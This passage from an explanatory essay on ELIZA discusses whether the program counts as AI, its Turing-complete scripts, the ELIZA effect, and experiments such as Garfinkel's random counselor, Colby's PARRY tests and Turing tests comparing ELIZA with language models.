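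The fourth program is an ELIZA that picks its replies at random, a change any programmer could make in a few minutes. It would find the same keywords and produce the same ungrammatical replies. It would also converse slightly worse. Weizenbaum's version cycles through its list of replies, so it doesn't give the same reply twice in a row when a user repeats a sentence. With random selection from a list of four, there would be a one in four chance of that happening.

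| Program | What its output depends on, besides the latest input | Deterministic? | Usually called AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine, fixed depth, one processor | Anything stored from earlier searches | Yes | Yes |
| Language model, likeliest token | The text so far | Yes, if the arithmetic is the same | Yes |
| Language model, sampling | The text so far and the random numbers | Yes, once the seed is fixed | Yes |
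| ELIZA with a random choice | Stored remarks and the random numbers | Yes, once the seed is fixed | No more than the original |

The chess engine and the greedy language model are deterministic and people call them AI, so determinism doesn't rule a program out. Adding randomness to ELIZA wouldn't bring it any closer to being AI.

Some people who call ELIZA deterministic may mean that it is predictable. Anyone with the published script can work out its next reply by hand, which is impractical for a strong chess engine or a large language model. The difference is in the amount of calculation, which isn't enough to make a program AI. A program that multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers isn't AI, even though most people couldn't do the calculation by hand.

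### Why language models vary at temperature zero

In everyday use, a language model's answers to the same prompt do vary, even with sampling turned off. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. His explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gives 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gives 0.1.

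He shows that the order of additions varies mostly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its long sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. Many engineers thought the order varied because a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. That explanation is mostly wrong, since a typical language model gives exactly the same results when a server processes exactly the same set of requests again.

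The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer. The lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

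Batching is only one cause. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the part of the serving software that computes attention, the step in which a model combines information from different parts of the text. The output changed for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that numerical precision also affects the output.

Whether a language model is deterministic depends partly on what counts as its input. The server He describes is deterministic if the input is the whole batch, but not if it is one user's request. ELIZA's users also shared a computer with other people, who could slow the program down but couldn't change its replies.

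None of this gives the language model a better claim to be AI. The variation comes from rounding, and the repair that removed it did not change the information the Qwen model contained about Feynman. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls removing such variation "a tractable engineering problem". By contrast, the subtitle of *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. Hydari and Iqbal point out that greedy decoding can make a model's text repetitive. That is a practical reason to let the model sample, but it concerns the quality of the text rather than whether the model counts as AI.

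### What people mean by pattern matching

The pattern-matching objection is harder to assess because "pattern matching" can mean several things, and a program may fit some of these meanings but not others. It can mean that a person wrote the patterns, or that the program didn't learn them from data. It can mean that the patterns concern the words themselves and not what the words are about. It can also mean that the patterns work only for cases close to the ones their author had in mind.

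STUDENT is a standard example of early AI, and it used much the same technique as ELIZA. Daniel Bobrow wrote it at almost the same time and at the same university, for a 1964 doctoral thesis at MIT. As Lane and colleagues note, it solved algebra problems stated in ordinary language. In one well-known problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 percent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45 advertisements. STUDENT replaces "twice" with "2 times", splits the sentences with templates and treats "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown. It then solves the resulting equations, without any understanding of what a customer is: 20 percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice that is 162. Bobrow went on to run the AI program at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm where Cosell wrote the Lisp copy of ELIZA.

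An expert system applies rules taken from specialists, so it too matches its input against patterns that people wrote. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. A typical rule adds weight to one diagnosis if a bacterium has a certain shape and reacts to a stain in a certain way.

| | ELIZA with DOCTOR | STUDENT | Expert system | Language model |
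|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the patterns | Weizenbaum | Bobrow | Programmers and specialists | Nobody |
| Learned from data? | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| What the patterns concern | Words and a few classes of words | Words, which it turns into equations | Facts about a case | Tokens; researchers disagree about how far the model represents what they are about |
| How far they carry | Any sentence gets a reply, often a poor one | Algebra problems in simple English | Cases that the rules foresee | Most subjects that people write about |

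If hand-written patterns disqualified a program, then STUDENT, MYCIN and most of what AI researchers built before the 1980s would not count as AI either. Some people would accept that and keep the term for programs that learn. By that standard, a network trained to imitate an ELIZA-style program would be AI but the program itself would not, even though the network does the same job slightly worse. Friedman and colleagues trained such networks. They generated 100,000 conversations from made-up scripts in the style of ELIZA and trained small networks of the type behind today's chatbots to predict the replies. The networks soon chose the right rule almost every time, but they made mistakes when copying long stretches of the user's words and when keeping track of the memory queue.

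A program can also use patterns that a language model helped write without becoming more like a language model. Shrager (2024) asked ChatGPT for a list of statements about *Animal Farm*, used a short program to turn them into an ELIZA script keyed to their main words, and ran it on Hay's reconstruction. When Shrager asked about the horse and the glue factory, the program correctly replied that Napoleon sends Boxer there. But "Napoleon is the bad one!" produced a statement about the sheep and their chant of "four legs good two legs bad", because both contain the word "bad". When asked who represents the working class, it replied that Moses represents religion. Shrager remarks that this was, in a simple way, using ELIZA like ChatGPT, since both draw on material that other people have written. The comparison is right about the source of the material, but ELIZA still chose each reply by looking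 for a keyword.

A better question about ELIZA is whether its patterns capture anything beyond the words themselves. Weizenbaum thought they did, a little. In the 1967 article, he calls the decomposition rules "hypotheses" about what a sentence might mean and gives the rule (0 MY (/FAMILY) DRINKS 0) as an example. Once a sentence fits it, he writes, we know that the subject is a family member and that this person drinks. The FAMILY tag does group words by what they stand for. But "My father drinks tea at four" fits the rule just as a sentence about alcohol would, and "My father drank himself to death" doesn't fit it at all. DOCTOR can use a match only to choose a reply, whereas STUDENT can combine two of its equations and get a number that appeared in neither.

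A critic could therefore object more narrowly that DOCTOR's patterns produce nothing the program can reason with. Unlike the usual argument against pattern matching, this objection would separate DOCTOR from STUDENT and MYCIN. It would not exclude every program called ELIZA, because the 1967 version could work out the area of a ball from facts the user had typed in, which puts it with STUDENT on this point.

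### What ELIZA's scripts can compute

A single ELIZA template, on its own, is plausibly too weak a mechanism for AI. Friedman and colleagues explain that ELIZA's templates are equivalent to star-free regular expressions, one of the most limited kinds of pattern that computer scientists study. No such pattern can test whether a sentence has an even number of words.

Repeated rewriting is far more powerful, and Hay and Peter Millican used it in 2022 to prove that the ELIZA of the 1966 article is Turing complete. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer with a tape of symbols and a list of numbered states. At each step it reads one symbol, and that symbol and the current state determine what it writes in the symbol's place, which way it moves and which state comes next. In Hay and Millican's proof, the user's sentence serves as the tape, the script's keywords serve as the states, and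 the rewriting instruction, PRE, carries out each step.

An ELIZA script could use the word HERE to mark a Turing machine's position on a tape of A's and B's. It could contain the decomposition rule (0 HERE A 0) with the reply (PRE (1 B HERE 4) (=NEXT)). Given B HERE A A, this rule carries out one step of the Turing machine: it changes the A after the marker to a B, moves the marker one place to the right, and passes B B HERE A to the keyword NEXT. The rules under NEXT carry out the following step, and the program prints nothing until a rule gives an ordinary reply, which would never happen with some scripts. Hay, who publishes code under the name anthay, has posted several scripts that work as Turing machines.

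The proof covers the program in the article but not the earlier version that Lane and colleagues restored, because that version has no PRE. The real ELIZA also had limited memory. By 1968, though, script writers did not need such tricks, because the extended version had conditions, arithmetic and branching. Its manual also describes what appears, according to ELIZAGEN, to be an interpreter inside the scripts for MAD-SLIP, the language ELIZA was written in.

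ELIZA's script language is Turing complete, so pattern matching is not too weak for AI: any AI program that runs on a computer could in principle run as an ELIZA script, however slowly. But this doesn't show that ELIZA is AI, because many simple systems are also Turing complete. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) describes a Turing machine that Kenneth Schweller built in the scripting language of Second Life, a virtual world where people use the language mainly to animate objects. Each script there has only 16 kilobytes of memory, but scripts can make up for this by passing messages along a chain. Someone could therefore write a chess program in this language, but that doesn't make a script that opens a door in Second Life AI.

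Language models do no better than ELIZA on this measure. Friedman and colleagues used Hay and Millican's proof to show that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can also simulate any Turing machine if it can write out its intermediate steps and read them back.

Computing power is a property of a programming language, and most programs written in the language use very little of it. Weizenbaum called a script "data" in 1966, but a year later he wrote that from one point of view a script is a program and ELIZA is its interpreter, the software that runs it. Seen that way, asking whether ELIZA is AI without naming a script is like asking whether the programming language Lisp is AI. Most people who ask the question mean ELIZA running the DOCTOR script.

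## What the ELIZA effect is and why scripted replies seem to show understanding

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding, feeling or intelligence than its workings support. The name comes from how people responded to ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. Applying the term requires a judgment about the program, because a user overestimates it only if it lacks what the user credits it with. That judgment is fairly easy for DOCTOR, since anyone can read the script and see that it records nothing about mothers except that the word "mother" has the tag FAMILY.

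### The name

It is unclear who coined the term "ELIZA effect". The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum, but he doesn't use the term in the 1967 and 1976 passages where he describes how people reacted to ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024), of Team ELIZA, quote two well-known writers on computers who were using it in slightly different ways by the mid-1990s.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995) as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into symbols, especially words, that a computer has put together. His simplest example is a cash machine that displays THANK YOU at the end of a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, though it only displays stored text.

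Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, wrote in *Life on the Screen* (1995) that we tend to treat responsive programs as "more intelligent than they really are". She thought a little interactivity was enough to make us "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object". Her version of the effect covers only programs that respond, which a cash machine barely does. She also writes about intelligence, while Hofstadter writes about understanding. These differ, since a user might feel that DOCTOR understood her grief without thinking it intelligent.

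Journalists often use the term more loosely. Smithsonian magazine uses it to mean projecting human qualities onto a machine, which would include getting angry at a printer as if it were a person.

### Four responses under one name

In practice people use "ELIZA effect" for at least four responses, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Response | What the person thinks | What would be evidence of it |
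|---|---|---|
| Taking the program for a person | Somebody is typing these replies | The person's answer when asked who is replying |
| Believing that it understands | This is a program, and it grasps what I mean | What the person still maintains after an explanation of how it works |
| Responding socially while knowing better | This is a program, and it grasps nothing | Politeness, confiding or attachment, together with an accurate description of the program |
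| Overrating its abilities | This program, or one like it, can do more than it can | The person's predictions about what it will do |

Some of the early subjects took ELIZA for a person. Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test", but he did not report how many subjects there were or what he had told them. The mistake was understandable, because a user at a typewriter terminal couldn't see what was producing the replies. Later experiments measured how often people make this mistake.

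It is harder to show that people believe a program understands them, because they can feel understood without believing that they are. A listener who commented on a 2019 episode of the podcast 99% Invisible remembered finding a version of ELIZA on a school TRS-80 in 1983. Part of the listener knew that someone had programmed it, but the listener also felt as if the computer "understood me". It is hard to tell whether the comment expresses a false belief or accurately reports a feeling.

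The same episode has a clearer example of users who knew they were talking to a program. Woebot, a chatbot that appeared on screen as a small robot, took users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind it, recalled that users complained when it failed to check in for a day or two. They told her team they knew it was just a chatbot, but that it felt like a "fun little dude checking in on me". These users were attached to the program but not mistaken about it. By Hofstadter's definition, they don't show the ELIZA effect, though many writers would say they do.

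Turkle had seen something similar among people who used ELIZA. In *The Second Self* (1984), she describes some who tried to trick the program into showing it was only a machine, and many more who avoided questions they expected to confuse it. Those who avoided such questions needed a fairly good idea of what would confuse the program, so they can't have been badly deceived about what it could do.

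People can overrate a computer even when it has printed nothing. Naomi Weizenbaum, Joseph's youngest daughter, told 99% Invisible that when she was about ten, she asked her father if she could use the computer alone. She said she somehow knew it would have powerful insights into people. She typed a question about what her sister Miriam was doing and waited a long time. Then she asked what Miriam was wearing, because she knew the answer and thought the computer might too. Her father had set the machine to work as an ordinary typewriter, so nothing happened, and she gave up in disgust.

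### The secretary

The best-known evidence for the effect is an anecdote that Weizenbaum told several times. In the 1967 article's version, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to talk with it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him if he would mind leaving the room. Weizenbaum thought this testified to "the success with which the program maintains the illusion of understanding". He then turned to a design problem: DOCTOR kept up the illusion by hiding its misunderstandings.

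He told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, whose introduction the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted. The events are almost the same. The secretary, who had watched him for many months and "surely knew" that ELIZA was merely a program, asked him to leave after a few exchanges with it. The retelling differs mainly in its lesson, which is now how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer. He concludes that even very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

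Weizenbaum begins the story differently in a recording that 99% Invisible broadcast. He says that he asked the secretary to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to make sure that everything was working. In this version, she didn't ask to try the program, and her employer was reading each line as she typed it.

Others have made the story more dramatic. In IEEE Spectrum's version she "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave, and the presenter of 99% Invisible says she was so entranced that she didn't want to stop. In Weizenbaum's own versions she just asks him to go, and he never says she gave a reason.

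The secretary's request shows that she did not want Weizenbaum to read what she was about to type, just as someone might shut the door to write in a diary. DOCTOR's conversations were printed on paper, and David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes a suggestion by Nick Montfort, who studies digital media, that people may experience a printed session differently from one on a screen because it leaves a record, as a diary does. The secretary may have felt that the program understood her. She may also have been curious about what it would print if she typed something personal, or she may have disliked typing while her employer watched. Naomi Weizenbaum also wanted to be alone with the computer, although it had not printed anything.

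The anecdote is therefore no evidence that anyone took ELIZA for a person, since Weizenbaum was sure the secretary knew what it was. It is weak evidence of delusional thinking, because he reports nothing false that she said or believed. It fits best with her responding to ELIZA socially while knowing it wasn't a person, though that is still a guess about her reasons.

Miriam Weizenbaum objects to the story for a different reason. She told 99% Invisible that she had always heard it as "soaked in arrogance" because her father treated the secretary's response as a sign of stupidity. Miriam thought it showed how much the woman needed somewhere to take her feelings. She rejects her father's judgment of the secretary but shares his assumption that the secretary was using the program to express her feelings, which he doesn't establish in any version of the story.

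No account by the secretary has been published. Berry and Ciston searched the staff lists of Project MAC for her and discussed whether she might be a composite of several users, or a running joke at MIT. They concluded that she clearly did use ELIZA, although their evidence is Weizenbaum's 1967 article. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of her name and were debating how to acknowledge her.

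They also point out that later writers have often confused her with the "young lady" of the published conversation. One person who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told them that the two were the same woman, but they could not confirm it. Even if they were, the published conversation would be a poor guide to what the secretary typed, because it differs from an archive copy from March 1965. The user hopes to get along with her father in the archive copy and with her mother in the published version.

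Two other reports in the 1976 book are better evidence. Weizenbaum once proposed setting up the system so he could examine everyone's conversations with it, say overnight. People accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts, and he took this as "clear evidence" that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person. The protest suggests that several users typed private things to DOCTOR. But people would also protest if an employer proposed to read their diaries, even though they don't think a diary understands them.

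Later in the book he writes that people who knew little about computers often insisted that the machine really understood them, even after he explained how the program worked. This is his best evidence that users actually believed it, because his explanations did not change their minds. But he doesn't say how many such users there were or quote any of them.

### The hope of automated therapy

Weizenbaum lists this emotional involvement as one of three reactions to DOCTOR that shocked him. Another was a widespread belief that ELIZA had demonstrated a general solution to getting computers to understand language. He thought no such solution was possible and that even people don't have one, since they understand each other only in contexts they partly share. He saw people react the same way to Terry Winograd's program, which followed English instructions about toy blocks and which he considered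 far more important than his own work. He was alarmed that a well-educated audience could make such "enormously exaggerated attributions" to a technology it did not understand. He expected the public to base decisions about technology on similar attributions and often decide wrongly.

Weizenbaum was also shocked that some psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could grow into an almost completely automatic form of psychotherapy. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, published a month after Weizenbaum's first ELIZA article, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed treating patients with a conversational program. In the passages Weizenbaum quotes, they say the program needs more work before clinical use. They add that if the method proved beneficial, hospitals short of therapists could adopt it, and one time-shared computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. They did not expect it to replace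 therapists, who would help design and run the system and would no longer have to treat patients one at a time.

Kenneth Colby, Weizenbaum's former adviser on SLIP, had practical reasons for wanting this. According to 99% Invisible, he had worked at a large, underfunded state mental hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month. The historian Pamela McCorduck suggests in the same episode that people might be more truthful with a machine because they think it won't judge them. Many therapists believed that treatment requires a live, warm human body in the room. In a news interview years later, Colby said this was an opinion, not a fact.

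Weizenbaum believed that a therapist must share the patient's experience of a problem and understand it through empathy. He could not see how a psychiatrist could think that "the simplest mechanical parody of a single interviewing technique" captured any of that. Colby and colleagues had described the human therapist as an information processor who makes decisions by following rules. Weizenbaum asked what a therapist who saw himself this way must think of his patients.

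John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended Colby, writing that using programs as therapists "would be moral if it would cure people", according to Smithsonian magazine. Weizenbaum's view had hardened by then. In 1967 he had written that psychotherapy was not his field and that work like his might conceivably lead to therapeutic developments. His doubts then were technical, and he expected unsolved problems in computing to delay Colby's plan for a very long time. By 1976 he held that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they could.

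Colby's proposal is a doubtful example of the ELIZA effect. He and his colleagues proposed using the method only if it proved beneficial, and a clinical trial can test that without settling whether the program understands anyone. A self-help book can likewise help a reader without understanding them. The quoted passages also show that Colby did not think DOCTOR was nearly ready, so he was not overrating it. The astronomer Carl Sagan was similarly careful. In 1975 he imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session, but he also wrote that no existing program was good enough for psychiatric use.

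Other psychiatrists seem to fit the description better. Weizenbaum told McCorduck that many in the Cambridge area were "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop the program for treatment. He said those he worked with at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious and helped him resist the others. This too is only Weizenbaum's account, from an interview that Berry and Ciston quote.

### What the user contributes

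DOCTOR's replies contain very little, so most of the apparent understanding has to come from the user. Weizenbaum's explanation begins with his choice of a therapist. If a patient says that she went for a long boat ride and her psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that the psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world".

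Casting ELIZA as a therapist solved a technical problem, because the program didn't need to store any facts about the things users mentioned, such as boats. It also gave users a reason to excuse the program's ignorance. Weizenbaum thought other roles might have worked too, and told a newspaper in 1984 that with another ten minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender.

Before their first conversation with DOCTOR, subjects were told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave the role. Weizenbaum found that the replies got worse remarkably quickly when someone did. The instruction makes his reports of emotional involvement harder to interpret. A subject who typed something painful about her father might have been confiding in the program or doing what the experimenter had asked, and the transcript would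 look the same. Weizenbaum does not say whether his secretary received the instruction.

During the conversation, the user credits the program with whatever would make its replies sensible. Weizenbaum mentions background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, and calls them "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". If a user mentions her mother and then, after a comma, her fear of her computer, she might take TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY as a shrewd suggestion that the two are connected, but the program only stopped processing her sentence at the comma.

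So a strange reply can improve the user's opinion of the program, because the user thinks of a more complicated reason for it and credits the program with that reason. Weizenbaum thought that when these explanations become too numerous or start to contradict each other, the user's whole image of the program may collapse, and the user decides that it is not so smart after all. In a test, the restored program printed WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. That reply would weaken the user's image of the program more than the question about the family does, because a user can find a hidden purpose behind an unexpected question much more easily than behind an incoherent sentence.

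The weakness of this account is that it allows a strange reply either to raise or to lower the user's opinion, and gives no way to predict which. The point of collapse must also depend on the user. The users Turkle watched steering away from confusing questions would reach it later than users who were trying to cause it. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments that might have located it.

In Computers and People he adds another reason, which applies to computers in general. Most people have no idea how a computer produces its results, so they fall back on the only model of thinking they have, their own. He writes that it is impossible to imagine a person who could imitate ELIZA but whose command of language went no further. A person who asks WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE can normally understand the answer, so the user expects the program to understand it too, and nothing in the question shows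 her that it can't. This explains why users overrate the program better than it explains why they become attached to it, since a user can grow fond of a program whose limits she knows.

### Garfinkel's counselor

An experiment by Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows how much a listener can contribute. He first published it in 1962, before ELIZA existed, and included it in his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He told ten undergraduates that psychiatry researchers were exploring a new way to advise people on personal problems. Each student described a problem over an intercom to a counselor in the next room and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments that the counselor could not hear.

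The counselor was really an experimenter who knew the answers before hearing the questions. Garfinkel had used a table of random numbers to set the answers, half of them yes and half no.

The students had no trouble getting through the session, and they heard the answers as advice about their problems. One Jewish student was dating a girl who wasn't Jewish and worried about what his father thought. He asked whether he should keep seeing her, and the answer was no. He commented that an outsider could perhaps see things he was blind to. Later he asked whether he should keep seeing her if his father agreed but seemed unhappy about it. The answer was yes, which surprised him, and he suggested that the counselor might not know his father well enough.

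When answers seemed to contradict each other, students supposed the counselor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper reason. Some suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on the suspicion, which tended to fade when the next answer made sense.

Garfinkel called the students' way of reasoning the documentary method of interpretation. They treated each answer as a sign of an underlying pattern, here the counselor's view of their problem, and used that pattern to decide what the answer meant. When an answer doesn't fit, someone who reasons this way will usually revise the pattern before giving up the idea that there is one.

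DOCTOR at least reuses its users' words, while the answers from Garfinkel's counselor had no connection with the students' questions. The experiment therefore supports Weizenbaum's claim that the speaker can supply most of the sense in a conversation. But it was small, and no comparison group received real advice. The students also believed a human counselor was listening, which gave them a good reason to look for sense in the answers. People who know they are using a program have less reason to do so, and the experiment can't show whether they would.

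Garfinkel then studied conversations with ELIZA itself, working with the researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to Shrager, Garfinkel was interested in how such programs make people interpret the replies themselves while making them feel they are having an authentic conversation. He never published the results, though researchers have since found transcripts in his archive.

Shrager argues that the illusion of understanding depends, as stage magic does, on interpretation, the normal process by which people assign meaning to everything they experience, rather than on an abnormal error in thinking. He adds that people sometimes misinterpret things but usually correct the mistake easily if it matters. Weizenbaum's 1967 explanation agrees, because he based it on how people treat each other. He told McCorduck that guests at a cocktail party often give suitable answers to remarks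 they haven't fully understood, and that this is necessary and "not cheating".

Weizenbaum's later phrase, "delusional thinking", fits this explanation badly. A delusion is a false belief held despite the evidence. The users who kept insisting that the machine understood them may have come close to that, but nothing he reports about his secretary suggests that she did. An ordinary process can also leave an impression that survives correction. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Similarly, a user might read the whole DOCTOR script and still feel understood during a conversation, without believing that the program understood them. The listener who found ELIZA on a school computer in 1983 seems to have been in roughly that position.

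## Experiments on how people judge ELIZA and later chatbots

Weizenbaum never ran the experiments he proposed, but other researchers have been testing how people judge conversational programs since the 1960s. In many of these tests, a judge tries to tell a program from a person. The answers are easy to score because each is either right or wrong, but they measure only whether people take the program for a person, which is one of the four responses called the ELIZA effect.

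### ELIZA at Massachusetts General Hospital

Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch used ELIZA in experiments at a psychiatric laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital. Quarton, a professor at Harvard Medical School, had met Weizenbaum while Weizenbaum was developing the program. In two papers published in 1967, the team presented ELIZA as a tool for studying conversations between two people, which are hard to study because each person keeps adjusting to the other. Shrager quotes their view that the program "allows the stabilization of one party". ELIZA's determinism was an advantage for this purpose because the program follows the same rules with every subject, so any difference between two conversations must come from the subjects.

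The team's script, YAPYAP, differed slightly from DOCTOR. Berry and Ciston quote an exchange from one of the papers. A subject types about having been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. The subject explains that the feelings usually start on the way to work, and the program asks for a little more detail. Neither reply repeats any of the subject's words, and the second would fit almost any remark.

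Printouts of the subjects' conversations were found decades later in Harold Garfinkel's papers. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, they are the only known examples of real people talking to ELIZA, apart from the published conversation, which is a doubtful case. Shrager reports that the YAPYAP script, found in the same papers, recreates the conversations exactly. The printouts are therefore a better record of ordinary use than the published dialogue.

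The team mentioned people's beliefs about the program mainly as a nuisance. They wrote that its plausible conversation often led to arguments over "the alleged intelligence of the computer", which could distract from what such programs might teach about communication. Shrager notes that the team was not explicitly studying how people interpret a program's replies.

Garfinkel recorded a series of discussions with the team while he was at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, quote a 1966 grant proposal in which he explains that such programs interested him because a researcher can read the rules behind the machine's half of a conversation, then look at what the user does to make the whole conversation seem reasonable. He suggested varying what researchers tell users about their partner, much as Weizenbaum had. He also suggested comparing replies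 that appear one at a time on a screen with a printed record that grows with each exchange.

In 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, Garfinkel and his student William Korn tested scripts on LYRIC, a teaching program that could hold similar conversations. They wanted to make the conversations fail, because a failure might show what users normally do to keep one going. In one run Garfinkel typed little except hesitations. When he typed "Well" and a row of dots, the program printed I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE. A few turns later it printed MACHINE DOWN. Korn also wrote two scripts that randomized the program's replies, similar to the random answers in Garfinkel's counselor experiment.

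Garfinkel thought that users had to do extra work to make sense of a program's replies, which left them more invested in the conversation and more satisfied with it. This might explain why people become attached to such simple programs, but the trial runs could not test the idea because Garfinkel and Korn did the typing themselves in the runs that Eisenmann and colleagues describe. The research seems to have stopped when they failed to get funding.

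### PARRY and the random patient

Kenneth Colby, who had proposed using computers as therapists, later built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. Unlike DOCTOR, it had variables that stood for emotions and changed during the interview. A "strong" version started with higher values and had a system of delusions, while a "weak" version was only suspicious. Colby describes his tests of the program in the draft chapter *Validation* (1974).

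Eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview the program PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia. Colby told them that the teletype was there to remove cues such as tone of voice, and told them only afterwards that one of the patients might be a program. They rated the patient's paranoia from 0 to 9 after every reply. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of the interviews. Of the 41 psychiatrists, 20 gave the real patient the higher final rating, 15 gave PARRY the higher rating and six rated them equal.

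Colby took this as support for his simulation. The comparison was less even than it appears from the numbers, since it used only three real patients, one of whom took part six times. An assistant also corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before PARRY received their messages, because the program could not process misspellings.

The psychiatrists' comments show how much PARRY benefited from being presented as a paranoid patient. One asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied NO ONE HAS ANY POWER OVER GANGSTERS. The psychiatrist called this a non sequitur but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Paranoid patients evade questions, so PARRY's interviewers could excuse a reply that missed the point, much as DOCTOR's users excused its lack of knowledge.

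Colby then asked judges directly which patient was the machine. He mailed pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a real patient, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists. He also built RANDOM-PARRY, which picked PARRY's replies at random regardless of what the interviewer typed, and sent its interviews to another 200 psychiatrists.

| Judges | Program | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
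| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY | 69 | 34 (49%) |

The last row undermines the case for citing the PARRY results as an early success in a Turing test, as people sometimes do. The psychiatrists did no better at spotting a program that ignored everything the interviewer typed. Colby concluded that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak". The judges read other people's interviews and could not ask their own questions. The samples were also small, and with 41 replies, the result for psychiatrists is compatible with a true accuracy of about 36 to 66 percent.

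Colby got clearer results by asking psychiatrists to rate the replies on particular qualities. They rated PARRY as more bizarre than the real patients, more disordered in its thinking and worse at comprehending language. They rated RANDOM-PARRY worse still on all three. So psychiatrists as a group could notice that a patient was failing to follow the questions, even though they could not say which patient was a machine. They could blame the illness for that failure. For the ELIZA effect, this means that mistaking a program for a person is poor evidence that someone believes it understands.

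### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, who taught communication at Stanford, and his colleagues studied people who knew they were using a computer. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had students take a lesson on a computer and then rate how well it had taught them. Some students entered their ratings on the same computer, while others used a different computer or a paper form. Those who used the same computer rated it more favorably, much as people tend to be kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks. Afterwards they denied that they would be polite to a computer.

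The students responded socially to a machine even though they knew what it was and it did not hold a conversation. Nass and Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social habits to computers automatically, without believing that computers have feelings. If that is right, a user who thanks a chatbot may not be mistaken about what it is.

In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and found that people were no longer polite to the computer. She suggests that the theory may apply only to technology that is still new to people. The original experiments were small, so they may also have overstated the effect from the start, and one failed replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It also doesn't show how people treat chatbots, which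 converse far more than a desktop computer running a lesson.

### ELIZA against language models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested ELIZA alongside three language models. In each game, a judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human and gave a reason. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. They took turns as judges and as the human partner, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

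In earlier, simpler tests, the judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was a person or a program. Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) describes a test in which participants recognized other people as human only 63 percent of the time, and ELIZA passed as human more often than the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In a later test by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time. Such figures are hard to interpret because a suspicious judge can call everybody a machine. With two partners, the judge knows that exactly one is human and can compare them directly.

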